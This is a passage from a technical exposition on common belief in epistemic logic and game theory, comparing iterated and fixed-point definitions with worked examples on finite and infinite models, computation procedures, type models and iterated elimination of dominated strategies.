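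Lismont and Mongin find fixed-point definitions easier to handle and conceptually richer, but they grant that iterated definitions are closer to the basic intuition. The iterated definition lists what the students must believe for the instructor's lateness to be common belief. The fixed-point definition requires that some suitable event exist, without specifying which one.

Lederman presents an influential argument that openness requires every finite order of knowledge, starting from the whispering professor. If she also whispers to each student that she is telling everyone, but adds that she is saying so only to this student, then everyone knows that everyone knows she is from Maine. Yet the fact still seems less open than after an announcement. She can extend the whisper to any finite order, so no finite order seems to be enough. Lederman points out that the argument needs an extra premise,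 that openness depends only on what people know about the fact and about one another's knowledge of it. The whispers may fail to make the fact open simply because they are strange and confusing.

Lederman uses the same method against the iterated form. In his case, a computer sends each student an endless series of messages, each in half the time of the one before, so that all arrive within a finite time. Each message tells the student that the others know of one more order of mutual knowledge, but do not know that this student knows it. At the end the students have every finite order, yet some people may still feel that the fact is not open between them. Lederman finds the case hard to think about, and it is weak evidence about a concept that people apply to everyday settings like dinner tables and classrooms. But it does show where the two definitions could differ, because the students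 reach every order only through infinitely many separate steps.

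## When the two definitions agree, and when they do not

The endless messages in Lederman's case can make the two definitions differ only if each message adds to what the students believe. This cannot continue forever in a finite Bayesian model, because finitely many states allow only finitely many events. Barwise found that the definitions differ in general, but in such a model they hold at exactly the same states. The proof is short and works for p-belief with any p above 0. This generality is useful because the definitions first differ when p is below 1.

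### The proof in a finite partition model

Let A be any event. Write A₁ for B∗ᵖ(A), the event that everyone p-believes A, then A₂ for the event that everyone p-believes A₁, and so on. The iterated definition requires the state ω to belong to every Aₘ. The fixed-point definition requires an event G that contains ω and satisfies two inclusions:

- G ⊆ B∗ᵖ(G), so everyone p-believes G whenever it is true. Kajii and Morris call such an event p-evident, and for p = 1 it is evident in the sense used so far.
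- G ⊆ A₁, so everyone p-believes A whenever G is true.

An event that satisfies both inclusions supports A.

Suppose that G supports A. The argument about the student's remark then works for p-belief as well. G lies inside A₁, and if G lies inside Aₘ, monotonicity and G ⊆ B∗ᵖ(G) imply that it also lies inside Aₘ₊₁. Every order of p-belief in A therefore holds wherever G is true. Monotonicity is the only property of B∗ᵖ that this half of the proof uses, so the model need not be finite, the players' information need not form partitions, and their beliefs need not be accurate.

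For the converse, we start from a state at which every order holds and look for a supporting event. The orders provide one because each is contained in the one before. This nesting follows from introspection and monotonicity, as it did for certainty. The only new step is that a player who does not p-believe A assigns probability 0 to p-believing it, which is less than p because p is positive.

With n states, the orders are constant from order n at the latest. If A₁ is the whole of Ω, every later order is Ω too. Otherwise A₁ has at most n − 1 states, and each change removes at least one, so there can be at most n − 1 changes. Once two successive orders are equal, all later ones equal them, because each order comes from applying the same operator to the one before.

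Let G be the event at which they stop. Then B∗ᵖ(G) = G, so G is p-evident, and G lies inside A₁, so it supports A. G also contains every state at which all the orders hold, which completes the proof. In the six-state die example, mutual belief of order 6 in any event therefore amounts to common belief.

When p = 1, the two definitions are equivalent even without introspection or finiteness, because certainty distributes over conjunction. Let G be the intersection of all the orders. At any state in G, everyone is certain of A₁, A₂, and so on, and therefore of G. So G is evident, whether or not the orders shrink or eventually become constant. Lismont and Mongin prove the equivalence along these lines for Kripke models, the standard models of epistemic logic, in which a player believes an event if it contains every state the player considers possible. Players in these models may be wrong about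 the world and about their own beliefs. For p below 1, this argument does not work, and without introspection the equivalence can fail in a very small model.

### Three states without introspection

Suppose there are three states, w, a and b, and only one player, so that "everyone" means just that player. At w the player gives a and b probability 1/2 each. At a the player is sure that the state is b, and at b they are sure that it is a. No partition produces these beliefs, because in a partition model a player holds the same posterior at every state they consider possible.

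Let p = 1/2 and A = {a}. The player 1/2-believes {a} at w, where its probability is 1/2, and at b, where its probability is 1, so A₁ = {w, b}. The event {w, b} has probability 1/2 at w, 1 at a and 0 at b, so A₂ = {w, a}. The event {w, a} has probability 1/2 at w, 0 at a and 1 at b, so A₃ = {w, b}. The sets continue to alternate and all contain w, so {a} is common 1/2-belief at w by the iterated definition.

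Yet no event supports {a} at w. A supporting event would have to contain w and lie inside {w, b}, so it could only be {w} or {w, b}. The player gives {w} probability 0 at every state, and gives {w, b} probability 0 at b, so neither is 1/2-evident.

The proof fails where it claims that each order is contained in the one before. At a, the player is sure that the state is b, and so is sure that they are sure of {a}, but they give {a} probability 0. At w, the odd orders hold because the state might be a, and the even orders hold because it might be b. Each of these possibilities has probability 1/2, which is enough for the orders that depend on it, but the player gives probability 0 to all the orders holding together.

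Two changes to the iterated definition remove the mismatch. One is to repeat the event inside every level: everyone p-believes A, everyone p-believes "A, and everyone p-believes A", and so on. Börgers and, separately, Fagin and Halpern studied this form in 1994, and Morris discusses it under the name "repeated common p-belief". The other is to keep A₁ as a separate condition at every level, so that order m + 1 holds when everyone p-believes A and everyone p-believes order m. In the three-state model, the orders are then:

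| Order | Plain iteration | {a} repeated inside each belief | 1/2-belief in {a} kept at every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {w, b} | {w, b} | {w, b} |
| 2 | {w, a} | ∅ | {w} |
| 3 | {w, b} | ∅ | ∅ |
| 4 | {w, a} | ∅ | ∅ |

Monotonicity alone makes both new sequences shrink. With repetition, for example, order 2 is B∗ᵖ(A ∩ A₁), which lies inside B∗ᵖ(A) because A ∩ A₁ lies inside A, and the same argument applies at each later order. Both sequences therefore become constant in any finite model, with or without introspection. The sequence that keeps A₁ at every order reaches the largest event that supports A, which is Monderer and Samet's fixed point. The sequence with repetition reaches the greatest solution of X = B∗ᵖ(A ∩ X), which is also common belief as Lismont and Mongin define it.

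These two fixed points can also differ. Suppose that at state s a player assigns probability 1/2 to each of s and t, and that at t the player is sure of s. Then {s} is 1/2-evident, and the player 1/2-believes {t} whenever {s} is true, so {t} is common 1/2-belief at s in Monderer and Samet's sense. It is not common 1/2-belief with repetition, because the player would have to 1/2-believe the conjunction of {t} and {s}, which is empty. Lismont and Mongin note that their definition coincides with Monderer and Samet's when beliefs are monotonic and always true, but not in general.

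### Infinitely many states

Morris describes a model with states 0, 1, 2, …, in which state n has probability δ(1 − δ)ⁿ for some δ between 0 and 1. Player 1's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … and player 2's are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, …. We can think of n as the number of seconds a machine ran before it stopped. Each player learns only which of their own cells contains n.

Let M be the event that the machine ran for at least one second. At 1, player 2 cannot rule out 0, so everyone believes M only from 2 upwards. At 2, player 1 cannot rule out 1, so order 2 holds only from 3 upwards. In general, order m holds on {m + 1, m + 2, …}. Each order removes one more state, so the orders never become constant, and no finite number of rounds is enough for every state. The two definitions still agree that M is not common belief at any state, because no state belongs to every order and the only evident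 events are Ω and the empty set.

In an infinite model, the intersection G of all the orders takes the place of the event at which they stop in a finite model. At any state in G, everyone p-believes A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and each of these events contains the next. By the rule for shrinking sequences, everyone then p-believes G. The rule holds because, by countable additivity, the probability of the intersection is the limit of the events' probabilities, and a limit of numbers that are all at least p is itself at least p. The rule would fail if p-belief required a probability strictly above p, because the events could have probabilities p + 1/10, p + 1/100, p + 1/1000, … while their intersection had probability exactly p.

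The two definitions can disagree if beliefs are not countably additive. We can add to the machine example a state ∞, in which the machine never stops. Suppose that at ∞ both players are certain that the machine will stop, but give probability 0 to every particular stopping time. Such beliefs can be additive for finitely many exclusive events, but not for countably many. For every finite time, each player is certain at ∞ that the machine will run for longer than that, so every order of belief in M holds at ∞. But the intersection of the orders is {∞}, and the players give it probability 0. No evident event supports M at ∞, because such an event would have to contain some finite state, and the players' overlapping cells would then force it to contain 0.

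Monderer and Samet proved the equivalence in 1989 for models in which every cell has positive probability, so each player has at most countably many cells. Kajii and Morris extended it to players who may observe a number from a continuous range. They treat events that differ by a set of probability zero as the same, so they generally cannot ask whether A is common p-belief at a single state, and instead ask whether it is common p-belief throughout a given event D. They prove that this holds exactly when some p-evident event contains D and implies that everyone p-believes A, with every inclusion allowing exceptions of probability zero. Whichever version of the players' posteriors we fix, the two definitions agree at almost every state.

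One of their examples shows how the orders of belief behave in such a model. Each player reads a number from a circular dial that runs from 0 to 1. The two readings differ by at most a small amount, say 0.01, and all such pairs are equally likely. The event is that at least one reading is more than 0.05 from 0.3. A player whose reading is within 0.01 of 0.3 is certain that this event is false. A player whose reading is within 0.02 of 0.3 cannot be certain that the other player's reading is at least 0.01 from 0.3, and so cannot be certain that everyone believes the event.

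Each further order rules out another 0.01 on both sides. Since no reading on the dial is more than 0.5 from 0.3, nothing with positive probability remains by order 50, and the event is never common belief. If the readings were always identical, the event would be common belief whenever it was true.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for an approximate form of common knowledge on any probability space. They define A as (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event G if two conditions hold. First, each player can determine the truth of some event that differs from G by a set of probability at most δP(G). Second, the part of G outside A has probability at most εP(G).

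Their iterated version requires a shrinking sequence of events for each player, with G as the intersection, and every event in a player's sequence must meet the same bounds for that player. They get the sequences from G by using G at every level, and they get G from the sequences by taking a limit, as Kajii and Morris do. The errors do not accumulate over the infinitely many levels because δ and ε are the same at each one.

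### Players who cannot combine their beliefs

When belief is not defined by probability, a player may believe each event in an infinite list without believing all of them together. Namachivayam studies people who learn from evidence that arrives over time and who can change their minds only a limited number of times. In this framework, a person can inductively know a proposition P if their evidence justifies accepting some true hypothesis within that limit, and that hypothesis together with the evidence entails P. Namachivayam proves that anyone who can inductively know two propositions can also inductively know their conjunction. This rule does not extend to infinitely many propositions.

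The machine example illustrates the difference. While the machine runs, the players know only that it has not stopped yet. When it stops, each learns which of their pairs contains the stopping time. Suppose neither player may ever change their mind, so each accepts only what the evidence has already proved. If the machine never stops, then for every m the players will eventually have enough evidence for order m of M, but they will never have proof that the machine will not stop.

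The intersection of the finite orders is {∞}, and nobody can know {∞}, so one more round leaves the empty set. Rounds after all the finite ones are called transfinite.

Namachivayam defines common inductive knowledge of P as the greatest solution of X = "P is true and everyone can inductively know X". Monotonicity guarantees that this solution exists, and transfinite iteration starting from Ω reaches it. Equivalently, P can become common inductive knowledge at a state if the state belongs to an event that lies inside P and that everyone can inductively know whenever it is true. If the players may change their minds once, they can assume that the machine will never stop and drop the assumption if it does. Then {∞} is such an event, and M can become common inductive knowledge when the machine runs for ever. Allowing more than one change of mind does not alter what can become common inductive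 knowledge.

Lismont and Mongin weaken the assumptions about belief further. In what they call monotonic neighbourhood models, each state has a list of the events each player believes there, and the only rule is that a player who believes an event also believes every event that contains it. A player may then believe two events without believing their conjunction. The proof that a supporting event implies belief of every order still works, because it uses only monotonicity, but the converse can fail.

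They prove the failure with a simple family of models. The states are 0, 1, 2, … and ∞, where ∞ here means a state that comes after all the finite ones. At each state, every player believes exactly those events that contain some earlier state. Nobody believes the always-true event Ω at 0, because no state is earlier, so order 1 belief in Ω holds on {1, 2, …, ∞}. Order 2 holds from 2 onwards, order m holds from m onwards, and all the finite orders hold together only at ∞. No state comes after ∞, so nobody believes {∞} at any state, and the next round leaves the empty set. The only evident event is the empty set, since the earliest state in any other event would need a still earlier state in the same event.

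Adding a state ∞ + 1 after ∞ makes the process one round longer, and the construction can continue through the ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Lismont and Mongin prove that for every ordinal there is a model that needs exactly that many rounds. In their iteration each round repeats the original event, so the failure has a different cause than in the three-state model.

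If believing an event means assigning it probability at least p, no fixed p above 0 can produce these beliefs in a Bayesian model. At state 100 a player believes each of the 100 disjoint events {0}, {1}, …, {99}, which requires p to be at most 1/100, and later states require smaller values still.

The earlier argument against strong completeness relied on common belief holding at every state where every finite order of belief holds. In the neighbourhood model this fails at ∞, so the argument does not carry over to merely monotonic beliefs. In 1995 Lismont and Mongin knew of no other proof that strong completeness fails for such beliefs.

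In *Common Belief in Monotonic Epistemic Logic*, Heifetz (1995) showed that within any one model, an iterated definition that may run through transfinite levels is equivalent to the kind of fixed point that Monderer and Samet use. In *Iterative and fixed point common belief*, he considered a logic with infinitely long conjunctions in which beliefs are only monotonic. There, common belief implies every level of mutual belief, including every transfinite one, but no level implies common belief, because Lismont and Mongin's models show that whichever level one chooses, some model needs more rounds. Heifetz concluded that the fixed-point notion is the more powerful of the two.

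Without monotonicity, even a supporting event does not guarantee that all the orders hold. Suppose a remark to the whole class is an evident event and implies that everyone believes the instructor will be late. A student may believe the remark was made but not work out that the others therefore believe the instructor will be late. Order 1 then holds without order 2.

*Formalizing common belief with no underlying assumption on individual beliefs* (Fukuda, 2020) replaces evident events with common bases. A common basis is an event such that, whenever it is true, every player believes all its logical consequences. An event A is common belief when a common basis is true and implies that everyone believes A. The higher orders of belief follow again, because "everyone believes A" is a consequence of the basis, so everyone believes it. This second-order belief is then also a consequence of the basis,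 so everyone believes it too, and so on. If beliefs are monotonic, anyone who believes an event believes all its consequences, so a common basis is the same as an evident event.

Fukuda applies the definition to games. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative is better for the player whatever the others do. Removing such actions may make other actions dominated in the smaller game, and these are removed in turn. In each round, players draw conclusions from their beliefs about the others' rationality, and such arguments normally rely on monotonic beliefs. With Fukuda's definition, players who have common belief in rationality choose only actions that survive every round, even if their beliefs are not monotonic.

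## Computing which orders of belief hold at a state

Working out the orders of mutual belief takes only addition, division and comparison, because each order follows from the one before in the same way. Start with an event A, the prior and the players' partitions. One round has four steps:

1. For each cell of each player, compute the posterior for A.
2. Keep every cell for which the result is 1 (or at least p, for p-belief).
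3. For each player, combine the remaining cells into one event. This is Bᵢ(A).
4. Take the states that belong to every player's event. This is B∗(A).

The next round repeats the steps with B∗(A) in place of A and produces (B∗)²(A), and so on. The procedure ends when a round produces the same event it started with. By the proof in the previous section, that event contains exactly the states at which A is common belief. With n states, the events stop changing by order n.

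In the die example, the procedure takes three rounds to reduce F, the event that the roll is at most 4, to nothing:

| Round | Event going in | Player 1's posteriors in {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5, 6} | Player 1 believes it on | Player 2's posteriors in {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5, 6} | Player 2 believes it on | Both believe it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1, 1, 1, 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1, 1/3 | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} |
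| 2 | {1, 3, 4} | 1/2, 1, 1, 0 | {3, 4} | 1, 0 | {1, 3, 4} | {3, 4} |
| 3 | {3, 4} | 0, 1, 1, 0 | {3, 4} | 2/3, 0 | ∅ | ∅ |

The last round that contains a state gives the highest order of mutual belief at that state. F is mutually believed to order 1 at state 1 and to order 2 at states 3 and 4. It is not mutually believed to any order at states 2, 5 and 6, although F is true at state 2 and player 1 believes it there.

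At state 3, order 3 fails because a chain from the second section, "player 2 believes that player 1 believes that player 2 believes F", is false. Player 2 assigns probability 2/3 to player 1 believing that player 2 believes F. The other alternating chain of length 3, which begins and ends with player 1, holds.

The procedure can also stop with states remaining. Rasmusen's *Notes on Common Knowledge* (2009) gives an example with seven states and the event {1, 2, 3, 7}. Alpha's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and Gamma's are {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6, 7}. Alpha knows the event at states 1 and 2, and Gamma knows it at 1, 2 and 3, so both know it at 1 and 2. In the next round, both know {1, 2} at 1 and 2, so the procedure stops and the event is common knowledge at those two states.

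Rasmusen also pairs Alpha with Beta, whose cells are {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. State 1 is the only state where both know the event. Since Alpha cannot tell 1 from 2, and Beta cannot tell 1 from 3, no state remains after the second round. The meet confirms both results. For Alpha and Gamma its cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and the event contains all of {1, 2}. For Alpha and Beta its cells are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and the event contains neither cell.

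### Following links instead of adding probabilities

When belief means certainty, we can skip the arithmetic. A player is certain of an event if every state they give positive probability is in it. So we can draw a link from each state to every state that the player gives positive probability there.

The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* proves that order k holds at a state exactly when the event is true at every state reachable from it by a path of k links. This refines Aumann's reachability condition for common knowledge, which covers paths of every length. The proof is by induction on k and assumes nothing about the links, so the result also holds when players have false beliefs.

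In the die example, player 1's links connect 1 with 2 and 5 with 6. Player 2's links connect 1, 3 and 4 with one another, and 2, 5 and 6 with one another. Every state also has a link to itself, since it has positive probability in its own cell, so any path can be lengthened by repeating a state. Order m therefore holds at a state exactly when the shortest path from it out of the event has more than m links.

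A path out of F must reach state 5 or 6. The shortest such path has one link from state 2, two from state 1, and three from state 3 or 4. Orders 1 and 2 therefore hold at state 3, and order 3 fails there, as the table shows.

For certainty, this method depends only on which states get positive probability, not on how large the probabilities are. Suppose the die is loaded so that 1 comes up once in a million rolls and the other five numbers are equally likely. If player 2 hears "1, 3 or 4", player 2 now gives the roll of 1 a probability of about one in 400,000. Player 2 is almost sure that player 1 believes that player 2 believes F, but order 3 still fails at state 3, because a link disappears only if the probability is exactly zero. The sizes of the probabilities begin to matter once the threshold p is below 1.

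### What each method costs

With n states and two players, each round of the first procedure reads every state's probability twice, once for each player, so n rounds take about 2n² readings.

The search for paths takes much less computation if we run it backwards. We mark every state outside the event with 0. We then give the mark 1 to every unmarked state that shares a cell with one of these, the mark 2 to every unmarked state that shares a cell with a state marked 1, and so on. Once we have opened a cell, all its states have marks, so we never open it again. The search therefore takes about 2n readings. For a million states this is two million, while the round-by-round procedure may need two trillion. The search also gives the answer for all states at once. If every state has positive probability, a state with mark d ≥ 1 has mutual belief of order d − 1, and a state that never gets a mark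 has common belief.

The first procedure can be as fast as the search for paths if we keep a running total of probability for each cell and, after each round, subtract only the probabilities of the states that have just dropped out. From order 1 onwards, a state that drops out never returns, so we subtract its probability at most once per player. Unlike the search for paths, this version also works for p-belief with p below 1.

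These amounts of computation are for a model that is already given. Lorini and Rapion (2022), in *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective*, study the different problem of deciding whether a given formula is true at some state of some model, for a language with a common belief operator. With two or more agents this problem is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the length of the formula.

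Lorini and Rapion also propose a computationally simpler notion, in which each agent has a list of explicit beliefs. A statement is explicit common belief if every agent's list contains both the statement and the further statement that it is explicit common belief. This implies common belief in the usual sense, but the converse does not hold. Deciding whether a formula has a model then takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, so the problem is in PSPACE.

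### How many rounds a model can need

The number of rounds depends on how far a state can be from the edge of the event. Suppose the temperature is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, all equally likely, and each player reads a different thermometer. Player 1 cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, so Player 1's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Player 2 cannot tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5, so Player 2's cells are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. The event is that the temperature is below 5, which is the set {1, 2, 3, 4}.

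| Round | Player 1 believes it on | Player 2 believes it on | Both believe it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} |
| 3 | {1, 2} | {1} | {1} |
| 4 | ∅ | {1} | ∅ |

When the temperature is 1, order 3 holds and order 4 fails. Player 1 cannot rule out 2, at 2 player 2 cannot rule out 3, at 3 player 1 cannot rule out 4, and at 4 player 2 cannot rule out 5. So player 1 does not believe that player 2 believes that player 1 believes that player 2 believes the temperature is below 5. The players therefore lack common belief that it is below 5, even though player 2's thermometer shows exactly 1 degree.

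If n states form a line and the event is "not the last state", each round removes one more state. Mutual belief of order m holds at states 1 to n − 1 − m, so order n − 2 holds only at state 1 and order n − 1 holds nowhere. With 1,000 states, mutual belief of order 998 holds at state 1, but common belief holds at no state.

When belief means certainty, no model with n states, all with positive probability, can take longer to settle than the line. This follows from applying the counting argument from the previous section to the event itself. The line has the same shape as the models used to prove that no ordinary formula expresses common belief.

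A large model can settle in far fewer rounds than it has states. *Reasoning About Knowledge* analyses the muddy children before the father speaks, when each child can see every forehead but their own. With n children there are 2ⁿ states, one for each distribution of mud, and a child cannot tell apart two states that differ only on that child's forehead. Each link therefore changes at most one forehead. If k children are muddy, it takes k links to reach the state with no mud, so "someone is muddy" is mutual knowledge of order k − 1 but not of order k. With twenty children, the model has more than a million states but settles within twenty rounds.

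### From cells to types

Game theorists often describe beliefs without a prior or partitions, using types, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. A player can be one of several types, and each type has a probability distribution over the other players' actions and types. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, stress that types are a compact way to write down the hierarchies of belief that players actually have, not things in the world.

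One of their examples shows how a single type generates a whole hierarchy. Row chooses among T, M and B, and Column among L, C and R. Each player has two types, here called r1 and r2 for Row and c1 and c2 for Column:

| Type | Belief about the other player |
|---|---|
| r1 | Column is c1 and plays L or C, with probability 1/2 each |
| r2 | Column is c1 and plays L, for certain |
| c1 | Row is r1 and plays T, for certain |
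| c2 | probability 1/2 that Row is r1 and plays M, and 1/2 that Row is r2 and plays B |

If Column is c2, Column's first-order belief is that Row is equally likely to play M or B. To find the second order, we replace each of Row's types with what that type expects Column to do. Column thinks it equally likely that Row plays M and expects L and C with equal probability, or that Row plays B and is certain of L. For the third order, we look up what Row thinks Column expects. Both of Row's types are certain that Column is c1, who is certain of T, so Column believes that Row is certain that Column is certain of T. Each further order requires one more lookup in the table, and four lines of the table determine all the orders.

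The distribution must cover actions and types together, and Dekel and Siniscalchi explain why with a coordination game. Two players each choose heads or tails and want to match. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and equally likely to expect heads or tails from player 1. These two beliefs do not determine whether player 1 believes that player 2 is rational, because player 1 may think that player 2 always chooses the side they expect from player 1, which is rational, or always chooses the opposite, which is not.

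Type models translate back into states and cells. A state specifies every player's type and action, and each of a player's cells contains all states that share that player's type and action. The type's distribution replaces the posterior, so step 1 of the procedure no longer requires dividing by the probability of the cell. Bach and Perea (2023) give general procedures for translating in both directions and show that both preserve every player's hierarchy of beliefs and any common prior. Translating a model there and back may not return the original unless one first reduces the models as far as possible.

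### Rationality as an event

With types, the procedure can evaluate common belief in how people choose, as well as in facts about the world. A player is rational at a state if their action maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs there. This depends only on the state, so the states where a player is rational form an event like any other.

Suppose Row chooses U or D and Column chooses L or R. Row's payoff comes first in each pair:

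| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Row is one of two types, a1 or a2, and Column is b1 or b2. In this small model each type always plays the same action, as in models that Aumann made popular:

| Type | Plays | Is certain that the other player is | Expected payoff | Expected payoff from the other action | Rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | U | b1, who plays L | 2 | 1 | yes |
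| a2 | D | b1, who plays L | 1 | 2 | no |
| b1 | L | a1, who plays U | 1 | 0 | yes |
| b2 | R | a2, who plays D | 1 | 0 | yes |

There are four states, one for each pair of types. The first round starts from the event that both players are rational, which contains (a1, b1) and (a1, b2). Row's type a1 is certain of (a1, b1) and type a2 is certain of (a2, b1), so only a1 believes the event. Column's type b1 is certain of (a1, b1) and type b2 is certain of (a2, b2), so only b1 believes it. So (a1, b1) is the only state where both players believe that both are rational. In the second round, both players are certain of (a1, b1) at that state, so the procedure stops. Rationality and common belief in rationality hold together only at (a1, b1), where the players choose U and L.

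At (a1, b2) both players are rational, but Column plays R because they expect Row to play D. Row is wrongly certain that Column is b1, which can happen because Row assigns probability zero to the actual state.

Dekel and Siniscalchi leave out beliefs about oneself, so belief in rationality concerns only the other players. At (a2, b1), Row is certain that Column is rational, Column is certain that Row is a1 and rational, and so on through every order, but Row plays D, which is irrational. The standard condition therefore requires both rationality and common belief in it. If players also have correct beliefs about their own choices, as in the calculation above, common belief in rationality already implies rationality.

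### The link to iterated elimination

We can derive U and L without types. U strictly dominates D because it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. Once we remove D, L gives Column a higher payoff than R, so we remove R too.

The rounds correspond to orders of belief. D disappears in round 1 because no rational player can choose it, whatever they believe. R survives round 1 because a rational player who expects D will choose R, as b2 does. R disappears in round 2 because nobody who believes that Row is rational can expect D. *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies* (Echenique and Friedenberg, 2026) states the classic result that, in finite games, an action survives m rounds exactly when it is consistent with rationality and belief in rationality of order m − 1.

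Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and Tan and Werlang (1988) proved the version with all orders, in which the actions consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality are exactly those that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated actions. The dominating alternative may be a random mixture of actions. The proof relies on the older result that, in a finite game, an action is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief about what the others will do.

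One half of the theorem can be proved round by round. A rational player chooses a best reply to some belief, so their action survives round 1. If they also believe that the others are rational, they assign probability 1 to actions that survive round 1, so their own action survives round 2, and so on.

For the other half, we construct a model in which each surviving action has a type that plays it. Each surviving action is a best reply to some belief about the others' surviving actions, since otherwise another round would remove it. The action's type holds that belief and expects each of those actions to come from the type that plays it. Every type in this model is rational, so rationality is true at every state, and an event that is true at every state is always common belief. The argument uses the fixed-point definition, since it never checks the orders of belief one at a time.

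The theorem describes which actions are possible across all type models, though a particular model may allow fewer. In the game of matching heads or tails, elimination removes nothing, but if each player has only one type, which is certain that the other plays heads, then only heads is rational. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe exactly which sets of actions can arise in this way. Each action in such a set must be a best reply to some belief about the other players' actions in the set, and the set must also contain every other best reply to that belief. An analyst who does not know what else the players commonly believe must allow for all such sets, and their union is the set of actions that survive elimination.

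A single model gives all the survivors if it is rich enough. Dekel and Siniscalchi use "complete" models, in which every possible belief about the others' actions and types is held by some type. They also require the sets of types to be compact and the beliefs to vary continuously with the type. Friedenberg and Keisler (2021), in *Iterated dominance revisited*, show that completeness alone is not enough by giving a finite game and a complete model for which the result fails.

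Other elimination procedures need a notion of belief other than certainty. A weakly dominated action never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Certainty does not justify repeatedly removing such actions, so Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, replace certainty with a form of belief in which players never entirely dismiss any action the others could take.

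Echenique and Friedenberg study games in which players can deliberately choose a random mixture of actions. In their example, Column's action R is strictly dominated. Row has a safe action that earns 2.1 against every action and two risky ones. One risky action earns 4 against Column's L and 0 against C, the other earns 0 against L and 4 against C, and both earn 4 against R. Eliminating single actions removes R in round 1 and then stops. But with R gone, tossing a coin between the two risky actions earns only 2, less than the safe action, so the coin toss is eliminated in round 2 although both actions in it survive. They prove that the procedure for mixtures never takes more than one round longer than eliminating single actions.

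In two-player games, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can carry out the elimination quickly. *Who Observes Whom* (FayazBakhsh and Fazli, 2026) shows that this depends on nobody seeing anyone else's strategy. In its model, some players observe the strategies of others, including any randomisation. The prediction is the largest set of strategy combinations in which every player can justify their part of each combination with a belief that stays inside the set and agrees with what they observe. Like common belief, it is a greatest fixed point. If one of two players observes the other, finding a member of the prediction is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. If three players observe one another in a circle, the elimination can go on for ever even when each has only two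 actions, because there are infinitely many mixtures to remove.

### Games with infinitely many actions

Suppose two players each name a whole number 0, 1, 2, …, and a player earns 1 for naming the larger number and 0 otherwise. Naming 0 never wins, while some larger number has a chance of winning whatever the player believes, so round 1 removes 0. Then 1 can no longer beat any remaining number, so round 2 removes 1, and each later round removes the next number. Order m − 1 belief in rationality leaves only the numbers from m upwards, and common belief in rationality leaves none. If longer orderings replace the whole numbers, the elimination continues past all the finite rounds.

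*Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble 2025) extends the theorem to more of these games. In infinite games, removing dominated actions and removing actions that are not a best reply to any belief can give different results, and the extension concerns the second procedure. The theorem was already known for bounded payoffs that vary continuously with the actions. Zoble extends it to bounded payoffs that are limits of sequences of continuous functions, provided that the sets of actions are locally compact, as the real line is. This covers payoffs with jumps, such as a prize for naming the larger real number.

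For more general payoffs, the hard step is giving each surviving action its own type. In a finite game, we can choose the justifying beliefs one at a time. With a continuum of actions, these choices must form a measurable function, or the types' beliefs about one another may not assign probabilities to the relevant events. Zoble proves that if the theorem held for every game with bounded payoffs on spaces such as the real line, every set of real numbers would have a well-defined length. The axiom of choice, which mathematicians normally assume, rules this out. Assuming the Continuum Hypothesis (that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers), Zoble also constructs a game in which an action survives every round of elimination but no type can justify it.

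## When certainty is not knowledge: zero-probability states and false common belief

In the die example, making a roll of 1 almost impossible still leaves the players without common belief in F, the event that the roll is at most 4. A roll with probability exactly zero can change this. Suppose that a 2 has probability 0 and each of the other five rolls has probability 1/5. State 2 stays in the model, and the rule for the whispers stays the same. The procedure for computing the orders of belief now stops with states remaining:

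| Round | Event going in | Player 1 believes it on | Player 2 believes it on | Both believe it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} |
| 2 | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} |

F is therefore common belief at states 1, 3 and 4. With the fair die, player 1 gave rolls 1 and 2 probability 1/2 each after hearing "1 or 2", and so could not be sure that player 2 believed F. Now the same message makes player 1 certain that the roll is 1, and therefore that player 2 heard "1, 3 or 4".

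The players' cells have not changed, so the meet's only cell is still Ω, and F is not common knowledge at any state. Hearing "1 or 2" does not rule out a 2 for player 1, even though player 1 gives a 2 probability zero.

### Common belief in something false

The event that the roll is not 2 now has posterior probability 1 in every cell of both players' partitions. It is common belief at every state, including state 2, where it is false.

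A smaller model shows the same thing. Suppose there are two states, x and y, the prior gives x probability 1, and neither player has any information. Each player then has the single cell {x, y} and gives {x} probability 1 at both states. So B∗({x}) = Ω, and since everyone always believes Ω, every later order is also Ω. At y, the players therefore commonly believe that the state is x. They cannot discover the mistake by reflection, because at y they also commonly believe that their common beliefs are true.

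Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, give a version with one person, who believes that the earth is flat. She is certain that she is right, although her information does not rule out that she is wrong. They show that if people always knew that their beliefs were correct, rather than merely being certain of it, belief and knowledge would coincide.

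When a common belief is false, every player gives the actual state probability zero, because each is certain of an event that does not contain that state. If the players share a prior that gives every cell positive probability, a false common belief therefore has prior probability zero. A modeller may still want to include such states, for example to describe what happens when people misread evidence.

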